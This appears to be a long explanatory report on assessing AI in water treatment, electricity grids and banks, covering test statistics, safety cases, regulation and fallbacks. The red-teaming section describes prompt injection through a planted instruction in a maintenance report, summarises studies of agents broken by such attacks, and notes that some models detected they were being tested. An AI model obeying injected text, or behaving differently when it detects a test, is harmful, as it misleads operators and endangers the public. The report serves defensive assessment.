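The engineers next ask who could deliberately cause a wrong dose. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks by when in the system's life they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. At the waterworks, an attacker could corrupt the historical data before training, alter sensor readings during use, or replace the model through the supplier's update system. The most dangerous attack would make the river look cleaner than it is, because the model would then recommend less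 chlorine.

The supplier may need remote access to maintain the model, and an intruder who steals the supplier's password gets the same access. NIST has built and demonstrated secure remote access designs for water utilities of different sizes. CISA and its partners also recommend sending data out of the plant's network to the AI system, so that the system needs no permanent connection into the network. The waterworks could do this by copying sensor readings to a separate computer and displaying the recommended dose on a screen, but an operator would then have to type the dose in.

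Assessors should examine the training data at least as closely as the software. Sensors drift, so engineers should compare old readings with laboratory samples. The recorded doses reflect what operators chose, and a model that imitates those choices will learn the operators' mistakes. The data also contain few examples of rare events, which matter most.

A buyer should settle several other points before signing a contract. CISA and its partners want suppliers to disclose where the model runs and which software components it contains, and to tell customers if the supplier learns that the model can give improper advice. They also want operators to be able to switch AI features off. This is becoming more important as manufacturers build AI into ordinary industrial devices, because an operator may acquire a model it never asked for.

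### How many clean tests are enough?

To measure accuracy, the waterworks has to define a failure. The World Health Organization recommends at least 0.5 mg/L of free chlorine after 30 minutes of contact with the water, so the model's recommendation fails if it would leave less than that. Counting failures is better than measuring average error because a model could be almost perfect on 360 dry days and dangerously wrong on the five wet ones.

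Suppose the waterworks wants to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 recommendations fail. It tests the model *n* times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(no failures) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

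Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, the waterworks needs about 30,000 tests without a failure (29,956 exactly). A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 tests.

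The same calculation shows how much testing it would take to demonstrate each safety integrity level. The table uses the levels for protective functions that are needed only occasionally.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failing when needed | Clean tests needed to show the upper end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
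| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A good model can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, twice as good as required, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. A supplier will then be tempted to fix the failure and run the same tests again. But a model adjusted to fit the test data can do well on those data and badly on new water, which is called overfitting. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies much the same statistics to learned and conventional software, but calls for extra care with overfitting. The waterworks should keep its test data away from the supplier and use fresh data after every change.

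### Why a storm breaks the calculation

The model makes 96 recommendations a day, so 30,000 of them take about 312 days. These tests are not independent, because the river at 2:15 is nearly the same as it was at 2:00, and a model that is wrong about one reading will probably be wrong about the next.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) examines an emergency braking system that uses a learned model to detect signs. The paper's calculations treat the detector's failures as random, although the detector always gives the same answer to the same image. If each miss is independent, confirming a sign over several images looks very reliable, but in the worst case the detector misses the sign in every image and the extra images don't help.

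For the waterworks, the number of separate storms is more informative than the number of readings. If the model handles all 12 storms in a year correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate per storm is about 22%. The waterworks can lower this bound with older records and laboratory tests on deliberately dirtied water, but not with 30,000 clean readings taken in mostly dry weather. For the same reason, engineers should hold back whole storms for testing. If they pick individual readings at random, nearly identical ones will end up in both the training and the test data.

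The formula also holds only if future conditions resemble those in the tests. A new housing development, a wildfire upstream or a replacement sensor can change the relationship between the readings and the right dose, and the old results are then no longer a reliable guide to how the system will perform.

Random testing may show that a model fails on one combination of readings in a million, but an attacker who finds that combination can use it every time. Accuracy tests therefore cannot replace red teaming.

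### Red teaming and manipulated inputs

The waterworks' red team should use a copy of the model that has no connection to the plant and try to lower the recommended dose by changing the sensor readings as little as possible. It should record how many sensors' readings it had to change. If a false reading from one cheap sensor is enough to lower the dose, the model needs a second source for that measurement.

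Agents and language models can also mistake text they are reading for instructions. If the supplier adds an assistant that summarises maintenance reports for the control room, an attacker could hide an instruction in a report to describe a faulty analyser as repaired. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a public competition to attack 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them, or about 3%, made an agent break its rules, for example by revealing private data. At that rate, someone who can try 100 times has roughly a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. When the researchers turned the best attacks into a benchmark, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

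Filters that detect malicious text help less than their developers' tests suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar tricks. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Those developers had largely tested their defences against attacks not designed to beat them.

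Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. But good test results can mislead if the models detect that they are being tested, as some did in AISI's replay of its July incident. An operator should assume that attacks will sometimes succeed and limit what a compromised agent can do. The maintenance assistant may draft a summary, but it should be unable to change the dose or silence an alarm.

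### Limits outside the model

The controller's fixed limits protect the waterworks from absurd recommendations, whatever their cause, but not from a plausible one that is wrong for the day. For example, a chlorine dose of 1.5 mg/L is well within the limits. Dirt in the river uses up some of the chlorine. If the water normally uses 0.8 mg/L, that dose leaves 0.7 mg/L to kill germs. After heavy rain, the water might use 1.6 mg/L, and the same dose would leave nothing.

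The waterworks therefore needs a protective function that responds to direct measurements of the water. It can install a chlorine analyser near the end of the tank where chlorine disinfects the water, with a trip that closes the outlet if the reading falls below 0.5 mg/L. Stored water then supplies customers while staff correct the dose.

At 35,040 recommendations a year, a model that fails once in 10,000 times would still make about 3.5 dangerous ones. If the trip fails no more than once in 1,000 times, unsafe water would get out at most about once in 285 years. Showing the same level of safety by testing the model alone would take about 30 million clean trials, or 855 years at the waterworks' normal rate, while testing the trip would take about 3,000. Engineers can also use failure records for similar valves and analysers, because hardware failures are closer to random than the model's.

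This result depends on the model and the trip failing independently. If both use the same analyser, a single false reading can make the model lower the dose and keep the trip from detecting the change. The trip should have its own sensor and power supply, and nobody should be able to change its settings from the network that hosts the model.

Designers sometimes want the safety system to use information from the model, because the model may detect an approaching problem before a simple sensor does. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proposes a way for a verified safety layer to use selected outputs from a learned model without losing its formal guarantees. At the waterworks, a cautious design would let the model's storm warning raise the minimum dose but never lower it. A false warning would then waste some chlorine, but the ordinary protection would still be in place if the model missed a storm.

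### Can an operator catch a bad recommendation?

Human operators in the control room are another safeguard, though probably a weaker one than they appear. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Doctors given only correct advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given some faulty advice.

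The trial was small and used written cases, which differ from a night shift at a waterworks. But the participants were trained professionals who had time to think and were free to ignore the advice. A tired operator who has seen the model recommend good doses for six months may well check less carefully than they did.

Alarms can make the problem worse. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose the model also warns of contamination and gives a false alarm on 1% of readings, or about 350 times a year. If there are 12 real events that year and the model catches them all, only about 3% of its alarms are real, and staff will soon learn to dismiss them.

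The waterworks can make human checking more effective by asking operators to enter their own estimate before they see the model's, at least on some shifts. It can also insert bad recommendations into simulator exercises and count how many the staff catch. Until it has these figures, its safety calculations should not assume that operators reduce the risk by much. Even an operator who caught half of the bad doses would only halve the risk, whereas the trip cuts it by a factor of a thousand.

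### Does the fallback work?

The waterworks used a conventional controller before it bought the model, and that controller can take over if it is still connected and properly adjusted. To test this, the waterworks should switch the model off without warning, on a day when the plant has plenty of stored water, and measure how long the chlorine level takes to settle. It should repeat the test at night and with the network down, because the old controller may depend on the same server as the model.

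A longer failure is harder to cope with. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by the OT Cyber Coalition, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents thought their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The coalition is an industry group that wants more government support for OT security, but the result is plausible, since companies rarely keep enough staff to run a modern plant by hand for days.

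Staff who stay can still lose skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish medical centres that had begun using AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, but in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall, but it supports regular practice without AI, such as one shift a month at the waterworks, instead of an annual drill that everyone has prepared for.

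### Trial running and approval

CISA and its partners recommend testing first on simple systems, then on realistic ones with actual hardware, and only then in the working plant. At the waterworks, the model should at first only recommend doses, while the existing process continues to set them and engineers compare the two. This stage should last at least a year, to include the spring floods and the summer heat.

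During silent running, only the operator's dose goes into the water, so when the model recommends a different dose, nobody sees what that dose would have done. Engineers can take a water sample at that moment and treat it with the model's dose in the laboratory. These disagreements deserve most of their attention, because they can learn little about which method is better from thousands of cases where the two doses are nearly identical.

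A named manager who is responsible for water quality and can refuse approval should then decide whether to approve the system, not the supplier or the team that has spent two years on the project. The approval should apply to one version of the model, one set of operating conditions and a fixed period. The waterworks could start by using the model in normal weather, with operators approving the doses, and extend its use to storms only after enough storms have occurred.

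### The safety case and the danger of advocacy

The manager needs a safety case, not just a collection of test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, such as "using the model does not increase the risk of unsafe water", and divides that claim into smaller ones that evidence can support.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
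|---|---|---|
| The model rarely recommends too little chlorine | Tests on data the supplier has not seen, laboratory tests, a year of silent running | Too few storms |
| The trip stops unsafe water | Repeated tests, failure records for its parts | A sensor or power supply shared with the model |
| One intruder cannot defeat both | Separate networks, red-team results | A supplier account that reaches both |
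| Staff can run the plant without the model | Unannounced drills | High staff turnover |

The structure of a safety case makes weak points easier to find. Thirty thousand clean tests support the claim about the model in familiar weather, but not the claim about intruders. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes AMLAS, an established method for building safety cases for machine learning. The paper stresses that a safety argument about a model is meaningful only in the context of the wider system.

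A serious weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the work largely as paperwork and missed the fire hazard. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued more generally that asking people to prove a system safe encourages them to look for evidence that it is.

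Nobody yet knows what a complete checklist for learned models would contain, although a checklist would leave less room for advocacy. The better remedy is to hire a reviewer to challenge the case by looking for a way that unsafe water could reach the public. The reviewer should not report to the project team. The waterworks should also set its pass marks before testing and record every failed test. If the reviewer finds nothing to change, the manager should be suspicious of the review.

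### Monitoring and the patching problem

Testing continues after approval. The waterworks can compare the chlorine level the model predicted with the level the analyser measures half an hour later. If the gap exceeds 0.2 mg/L three times in a row, the old controller should take over automatically. It should also take over when the river is dirtier than in any of the tests, even if the model still seems to work well. Sheh and Stanley similarly want monitoring systems to detect conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified the AI.

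Any change to the model reopens the assessment. Statistically, a retrained model is a new model, so its count of clean tests restarts at zero. The trip, the networks and the drills are unaffected, so the waterworks need not reassess them. But it should replay the old test data, collect new data, and run the new version silently for a while. A report on the website of Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, lists updates among the characteristics that affect the adoption and assurance of AI components.

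Security patches are more difficult because delaying them is also dangerous. AI is finding software flaws faster, and attackers can use a flaw as soon as they learn of it. In November 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Experts told the newspaper that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems.

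*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), described problems that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. A communications failure grounded aircraft for hours. The problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions, and the Trump administration said there was no sign that they were linked or that attackers had caused them. It is therefore unclear how many outages hurried patching caused, but several large organisations with far more engineers than a waterworks had trouble with their own software.

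The waterworks should decide how soon to patch a flaw by considering whether an attacker can reach it and what happens if the patch goes wrong, rather than by following a blanket deadline. If the flaw is in the computer that runs the model, the waterworks can disconnect that computer the same day and let the old controller set the dose. With this fallback working, engineers have time to install the patch on a copy, replay a year of readings and check that the recommendations have not changed.

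The trip has no such substitute. If a flaw affects it, engineers should block network access to it immediately, test the patch on an identical device, and install it while someone measures the chlorine by hand. They should not patch the trip and the model's computer on the same day, because a faulty update could then disable both.

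## How is AI assessed in energy systems?

Power lines store almost no electricity, so generators must always produce as much as customers are using. Engineers monitor this balance through the grid's frequency, the number of cycles its alternating current completes each second. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, because the spinning generators slow down, and rises when supply exceeds demand. Ahmadi's *Volta programme* lists holding the frequency at 50 hertz (Hz) among the tasks of Britain's electricity control centre, which the National Energy System Operator (NESO) runs.

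Small deviations in grid frequency are harmless. Batteries can respond within about a second, and power stations take over in the following minutes. But if the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage and can black out a whole country. Any power station can stop without warning, so grid operators keep enough reserve to replace the largest unit on the system at any time.

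After a lightning strike in England on 9 August 2019, a wind farm, a gas-fired power station and many small generators disconnected almost together, and the grid lost nearly 1,900 megawatts (MW). This exceeded the grid operator's automatic reserve of about 1,000 MW, which was enough for the largest single loss it expected. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and relays automatically cut off about a million customers to save the rest of the system. Most had power again within 45 minutes.

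### When does a forecast error become an emergency?

In a system with 40 gigawatts (GW) of demand, roughly Britain's on a winter evening, a forecast that is 2% too low leaves the grid 800 MW short, and one that is 5% too low leaves it 2,000 MW short. The smaller shortfall would use up most of the automatic reserve that Britain held in August 2019, and the larger one is twice that reserve. Texas plans for a sudden loss of about 2,800 MW, the output of two nuclear units, but its summer demand is also about twice as high.

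Grid operators don't normally use automatic reserve for forecast errors. They also keep slower reserve, such as gas engines that can start within minutes. Suppose the 40 GW system has 1,000 MW of automatic reserve and 1,500 MW of slower reserve, and its largest unit produces 1,000 MW.

| | Forecast 2% too low | Forecast 5% too low |
|---|---|---|
| Missing power | 800 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Slower reserve left | 700 MW | None |
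| Automatic reserve left | 1,000 MW | 500 MW |
| Shortage if the largest unit then fails | None | 500 MW |

With the 5% error, customers keep their power at first, but the grid can no longer survive the loss of its largest unit. The emergency begins at that point, which in this example is when the error passes 1,500 MW, or 3.75% of demand. The operator would then call for emergency imports or pay factories to use less power, and cut customers off if that failed.

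A forecasting error is much less serious if engineers notice it early. An operator that discovers a 2,000 MW error at breakfast can usually start more power stations before the evening peak, but one that discovers it twenty minutes before the peak has little except its reserve. A utility should therefore judge a forecasting model by its largest errors in forecasts made a few hours ahead, as well as by its average error. NESO's *Volta*, a programme to develop new control-room tools, includes a project on scheduling power stations between a day and four hours ahead.

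Rare weather produces many of the largest forecasting errors. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) reports that planners in Texas had expected demand to peak at 57 GW in a typical winter and 67 GW in an extreme one. Demand reached 69 GW in February 2021, and ERCOT, the Texan grid operator, later estimated that it would have reached about 77 GW without the power cuts. At the worst point, ERCOT had to disconnect 20 GW of demand. A better demand forecast would have helped but could not have prevented the blackouts, because the cold also disabled power stations and their gas supplies.

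### Which uses of AI could do the most harm?

Forecasting is the most established use of AI in energy systems and usually the least dangerous, because reserve capacity absorbs ordinary errors. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) covers machine learning in both forecasting and grid planning. NESO uses solar forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a British non-profit, and has been developing a new real-time demand predictor. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Santee Cooper, a public utility in South Carolina, is working with Google on AI-driven forecasts.

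Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, uses image-recognition models to help inspect photographs of its power lines. Missed faults are more dangerous than false alarms, which waste engineers' time. In 2018 a worn hook on one of PG&E's transmission towers broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. Energy companies are also trying generative AI for maintenance. At an Ofgem workshop in February 2026, participants discussed a pilot on equipment data and called for audit trails, stated confidence levels and human accountability.

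Advice to control rooms can affect the whole grid within minutes. NESO's engineers schedule power stations through a largely manual process with 47 steps, according to the registration document for a £1 million AI project. The project set out to discover whether an AI adviser could recommend schedules and test them against different scenarios, with engineers still making the decision. American engineers are working on a related problem, the many alarms that even ordinary weather can set off. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presented a tool that uses an AI model to help interpret these alarms. The model runs on the operator's own premises, so it does not depend on a cloud service.

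Automatic control is riskier because nobody checks each action. Grids have used automatic relays and controllers for decades, but these follow fixed rules. Learned control is so far more common at the edges of the grid. Octopus Energy, a British supplier, uses software called Kraken to decide when customers' cars charge. One car has little effect on the grid, but 143,000 home chargers working at once would draw about 1,000 MW, as much as the reserve Britain held in August 2019. *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026) reported to the British government that autonomous grid operation was not mature or commonplace anywhere in the world.

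The worst possible accident in an energy system would be at a nuclear plant, but not every use of AI there is dangerous. At Diablo Canyon in California, PG&E uses generative AI to search technical documents. A wrong search result could mislead an engineer, but the search tool cannot operate the reactor. An AI system that controlled the reactor's cooling would belong at the top of the ranking.

*AI systems in the energy sector*, a journal article with co-authors from the French grid operator RTE, offers a more formal way to rank risks. It compares six AI systems in pairs on several criteria and combines the results into an overall order. Experts rank the criteria by importance, and this ranking determines how much weight each one gets. An expert who cares most about blackouts will therefore rank the systems differently from one who cares most about customers' privacy, and the method can show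 such disagreements but not settle them.

### Ofgem's guidance

Ofgem published the first edition of *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in May 2025 and a second edition a year later. The second edition expands the guidance on transparency, partly because companies had begun to use AI agents. Neither edition creates new legal duties. Energy companies must already meet their licence conditions, and the guidance describes good practice for meeting them when using AI.

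The regulator Ofgem accepts in *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained". It therefore wants companies to assess the equipment and people around the model too. A company should be able to show why it needs AI instead of an older technology, how the system could fail, what would limit the damage and how staff would notice a problem.

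For forecasting, Ofgem suggests combining AI models with traditional ones, or using AI only in the conditions that suit it. For physical equipment, it recommends protective systems that keep the plant in a safe state, and training so that staff can recognise a malfunction and intervene. The guidance does not set a maximum forecast error or a minimum number of tests. This allows it to cover very different uses, but a company can follow it and still not know whether its evidence is good enough.

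The company checks its own evidence before switching the system on and does not need Ofgem's approval. If something goes wrong, Ofgem can investigate and fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaching its licence. A company cannot defend itself by blaming the AI or pass its responsibility to a supplier, but Ofgem may take its use of recognised standards into account.

The industry persuaded Ofgem to soften at least one demand. The draft guidance stated that organisations were "expected to designate an AI officer". Energy UK (2025), the industry's trade association, objected that this was too prescriptive. In the 2026 edition, Ofgem only asks companies to consider the benefits of such a post. The softer wording seems right for a small supplier, but a company that lets AI control large amounts of power should have to name somebody who can turn the AI off.

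In its June 2026 call for input on AI assurance, Ofgem noted that the sector had limited ways to monitor AI performance in real time and had trouble fitting AI into existing safety arrangements. It also asked how rigorous checks should be for safety-critical uses.

### American reliability standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and six regional bodies audit most of the companies that must follow them. Fines can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day.

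One NERC standard requires grid operators to hold enough reserve to cover their most severe single loss and normally to restore the balance within 15 minutes. Another requires them to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. Operators must employ certified control-room staff. Auditors check records of the reserves, assessments and disturbances. These standards apply whether an engineer uses a learned model or a spreadsheet, but they do not specify how auditors should test the model.

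A NERC white paper, summarised by the American Public Power Association, examines AI in real-time grid operations and links interest in AI to the grid's growing complexity. Like other NERC white papers, it is not binding. NERC's recent rule-making has focused more on AI's demand for electricity. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM, the largest American grid operator, sent FERC separate proposals on large computing loads in November 2026. Data centres can upset the balance of supply and demand by disconnecting as well as by using too much power. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand in Virginia dropped off the grid after a power-line fault.

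The cybersecurity standards partly address this problem by requiring utilities to record the approved software and settings on important computers and to control changes to them. But Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a supplier can update a model and change how a tool behaves without changing that record. An auditor would then find the records in order even though the control room was using a tool that nobody had tested. Utilities could close this gap by recording the model's version and requiring suppliers to announce every update.

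NERC is reviewing these standards. The *CMEP February 2026 Update Letter* from ReliabilityFirst (2026), one of the regional bodies, describes a NERC roadmap for finding gaps in them and responding to new risks. In March, FERC (2026) approved 11 revised standards that let utilities make more use of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share the same hardware. A utility could use them to run a new version of an AI model beside the old one before switching over.

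Existing rules for engineering models offer a better precedent for testing AI. In February 2026 FERC approved updated standards on the data and models that grid planners and operators need. NERC already requires planners to regularly compare their grid models with the grid's actual behaviour. It could extend this requirement to machine-learning forecasts and have auditors examine their errors on the hardest days of the year.

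### Energy Department laboratories

The US Department of Energy funds tests of grid technology but does not supervise grid operators' use of AI. Operators do not have to give the department any evidence. Its laboratories and their partners design the tests and check the results themselves.

The national laboratories' main advantage is realistic simulation. NREL's *Control Room of the Future* describes a simulator that covers the whole Western Interconnection, the grid that serves the western United States and parts of Canada and Mexico. NREL, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, is using the simulator to develop a virtual assistant for control-room staff. The laboratory has also developed eGridGPT, a language model for grid operators. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has studied a more ambitious use, in which a learned model chooses emergency actions in real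 time. Its HADREC project used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results over many simulated attempts.

A simulator lets engineers repeat a disaster hundreds of times without cutting off customers, but it contains only the physics and faults that its designers included. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power after a rapid series of voltage rises and generator disconnections. A simulator that tested only whether supply matched demand would not have shown this problem.

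### The nuclear regulators' joint paper

In September 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published their first joint principles on AI. ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024) presents the paper as a step towards using AI where it is safe and secure. The regulators advise companies to manage an AI system according to how bad a failure would be and how much the system can do without a person (Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*). A system that adjusts cooling by itself ranks higher on both than a document search tool.

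*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), covers topics including how people work with AI, how to fit it into existing plant and how to document its safety, according to a briefing by the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024). The paper is neither a set of requirements nor official guidance, but it carries authority because the same regulators license nuclear plants.

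In Britain, a nuclear company must maintain a safety case, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can examine it and refuse permission for important changes. An American plant must analyse a proposed change and ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence amendment if the change could significantly affect safety. Both regulators can therefore stop a risky AI system before a plant uses it. In 2023 the NRC expected to receive licence applications involving AI within a few years, according to Nuclear News' *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* (2023).

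| Framework | Evidence from the operator | Who checks it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofgem's guidance | Risk assessment, test results, plans for failure, monitoring | The company, then Ofgem if it investigates | Voluntary, but licences are binding |
| NERC's standards | Records of reserves, grid assessments, staff and software changes | Regional auditors, overseen by FERC | Mandatory, with no specific test for AI |
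| Energy Department testing | None required | The laboratory and its partners | Voluntary |
| Nuclear regulation | Safety case or analysis of the change | ONR, the NRC or the Canadian regulator | Licences are binding; the joint paper is not |

### What have experiments found?

Experiments with manipulated forecasts suggest that an attacker may not need to break into the grid operator's network to cause harm. In 2019 Yize Chen, Yushi Tan and Baosen Zhang published *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*. They assumed an attacker who could alter the temperature data that a forecasting model received from an online weather service, but knew nothing about the model's design. Changing only the temperatures could push the demand forecast up or down, which in simulations raised costs or forced the grid to cut customers off.

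A small false reading can have a large effect in a country that heats with electricity. RTE estimates that French demand rises by about 2,400 MW for each degree the temperature falls in winter. An attacker who made the forecast one degree too warm could therefore cause a larger error than the 5% error in the example above. But the experiment tested forecasting models outside a real control room, where an engineer might notice that one weather service disagreed with the rest.

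Learned grid control is less mature. In 2025, Marchesini and colleagues published *RL2Grid*, a set of tests designed with grid operators and built on RTE's simulation software. A model has to keep a simulated grid running by changing how power lines connect at substations or by adjusting generators. The number of choices grows very quickly. A substation with ten connections and two bars to attach them to has 2⁹, or 512, possible arrangements, and two such substations have more than 262,000 between them.

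The researchers added safety limits and rules of thumb from human operators, then tried standard reinforcement learning methods. They concluded that real grids would need new methods. The largest test network is modelled on one with 118 connection points, whereas France's transmission grid has more than 2,000 substations. The tests also cannot reproduce everything that happens in a control room, such as a call from a repair crew that has found a damaged cable.

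Language models do better when other software does the calculations. In *GridMind* (2025), Hongwei Jin, Kibaek Kim and Jonghwan Kwon connected several language models to conventional engineering programs. A user could ask in ordinary English for the cheapest safe way to run a network, or for the effect of losing a power line. The language model chose the right program and explained the program's answer. All the models they tested produced correct solutions on standard test networks, and smaller models were about as accurate as larger ones.

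This is encouraging for planning work, where an engineer has time to check the result, but it is weaker evidence for emergencies. The test networks are public and tidy, while operators in a real control room may face missing measurements and dozens of alarms, with only a few minutes to act. A useful next experiment would be to give certified staff the same simulated emergency with and without the assistant, include some wrong advice, and measure the speed and quality of their decisions.

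### Is it worse to approve too early or too late?

Delaying the use of AI can make the grid less reliable. Between December 2023 and June 2025, the number of balancing instructions from NESO's control room rose tenfold to more than 200,000, according to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026). Wind farms, batteries and electric cars give engineers much more to coordinate, and a manual process that worked with a few dozen large power stations may itself become a risk.

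Uncertain rules add to the delay. From about 80 survey responses and more than 40 expert interviews, Yu found that companies may avoid even mature tools when they do not know what evidence will satisfy a regulator. Companies also have weak incentives to adopt these tools, because they bear the cost and risk while much of the benefit goes to the wider system. Frontier Economics' *AI in energy* similarly argues that clearer expectations from Ofgem would help worthwhile investments go ahead. Frontier sells advice to companies, but this argument does not depend on its interests.

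The right amount of caution depends on what the AI is used for, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a better forecast lets the 40 GW system hold 200 MW less reserve, and that reserve costs £10 per megawatt per hour. This would save 200 × £10 × 8,760 hours, or about £17.5 million a year. London Economics estimated in 2013, for Ofgem and the government, that a lost megawatt-hour costs British customers about £17,000. At that price, cutting off 500 MW of demand for an hour costs £8.5 million, so delaying the forecast by a year would cost about as much as two such cuts.

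Suppose an automatic controller would save the same amount but could black out the whole system. Losing 40 GW for ten hours would cost about £6.8 billion, so the controller would be worthwhile only if it added less than a 0.26% chance (about 1 in 390) of such a blackout each year. Showing this from an operating record alone would be impossible in practice, because it would take nearly 1,200 years without a failure. The evidence would have to come mainly from independent limits and a working fallback.

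The calculation can also favour faster approval. If a control-room tool cut the yearly chance of a national blackout from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, each year of delay would cost an expected £34 million. A regulator that counts only the accidents a new tool might cause will therefore be too cautious. But the company should have to show, with more than a promising simulation, that the tool reduces the risk.

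A year-long silent trial like the waterworks' should usually be enough for forecasts. Waiting for a complete theory of AI assurance would waste money and possibly make the grid less safe. Automatic control should be introduced much more slowly. The UK government suggests staged deployment, silent trials and a gradual transfer of responsibility, which would let engineers stop at any stage if the evidence was poor.

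The British government is moving slowly. Yu's final review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, came out in September 2026 and recommended faster use of proven tools and clear governance for more autonomous ones. In June Yu had expected a government strategy before the end of the year, but McCluskey put the strategy off until 2027 in *Minister McCluskey speech on AI for clean energy vision*.

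Private companies can adopt AI faster than the grid operator, NESO. The government warns that a large company managing batteries and cars could begin to influence a local grid in ways the network company cannot see. Strict checks on NESO would do little about that. Ofgem should instead base its demands on how much power a system can switch at once. A reasonable starting point would be 300 MW, the threshold for remotely controlled appliances in Britain's cybersecurity bill. Above it, a company would have to show that a faulty update could not switch all its devices on or off together, and that NESO could override the software.

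## How is AI assessed in banks and financial markets?

Banks had formal rules for checking their models long before regulators wrote guidance on AI for energy companies. A small mistake in a bank's model can be very expensive. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office, partly because a new model understated the risk. A spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made prices look about half as volatile as they were.

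Model risk management is the set of rules banks follow to document, test, challenge and monitor the models they rely on. American regulators had published such rules in April 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7, so JPMorgan already had instructions it could have used to catch the error.

### The steps of model risk management

Suppose a bank has a predictive model that scores every payment for fraud risk. The bank first records the model's owner, its purpose, the data it uses and the version running in an inventory of models.

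The bank then ranks the model by importance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the current American guidance, bases importance on the model's purpose and on how much business its output affects. A model that can delay millions of payments ranks high. The bank may only need to list a low-ranking model, such as one that predicts the number of customer calls, and check occasionally that its role has not grown.

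People who did not build the model then validate it. The Federal Reserve calls this "effective challenge", and the reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing to get the model changed. They examine the reasoning behind the design and compare the model's output with what happened. For a fraud model, they should test it on payments made after the training data ends, because criminals change their methods.

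The bank also limits what the model may do. It might let the model hold a payment for two hours but not close an account. If the bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can set tighter limits or monitor the model more closely in the meantime.

After launch, staff keep comparing the model's output with real outcomes. The bank adjusts, rebuilds or withdraws a model that no longer performs well. It should set the threshold for withdrawal in advance, because the people who use the model every day will usually want to delay withdrawing it. It also has to maintain its older fraud rules so that it can return to them if it withdraws the model.

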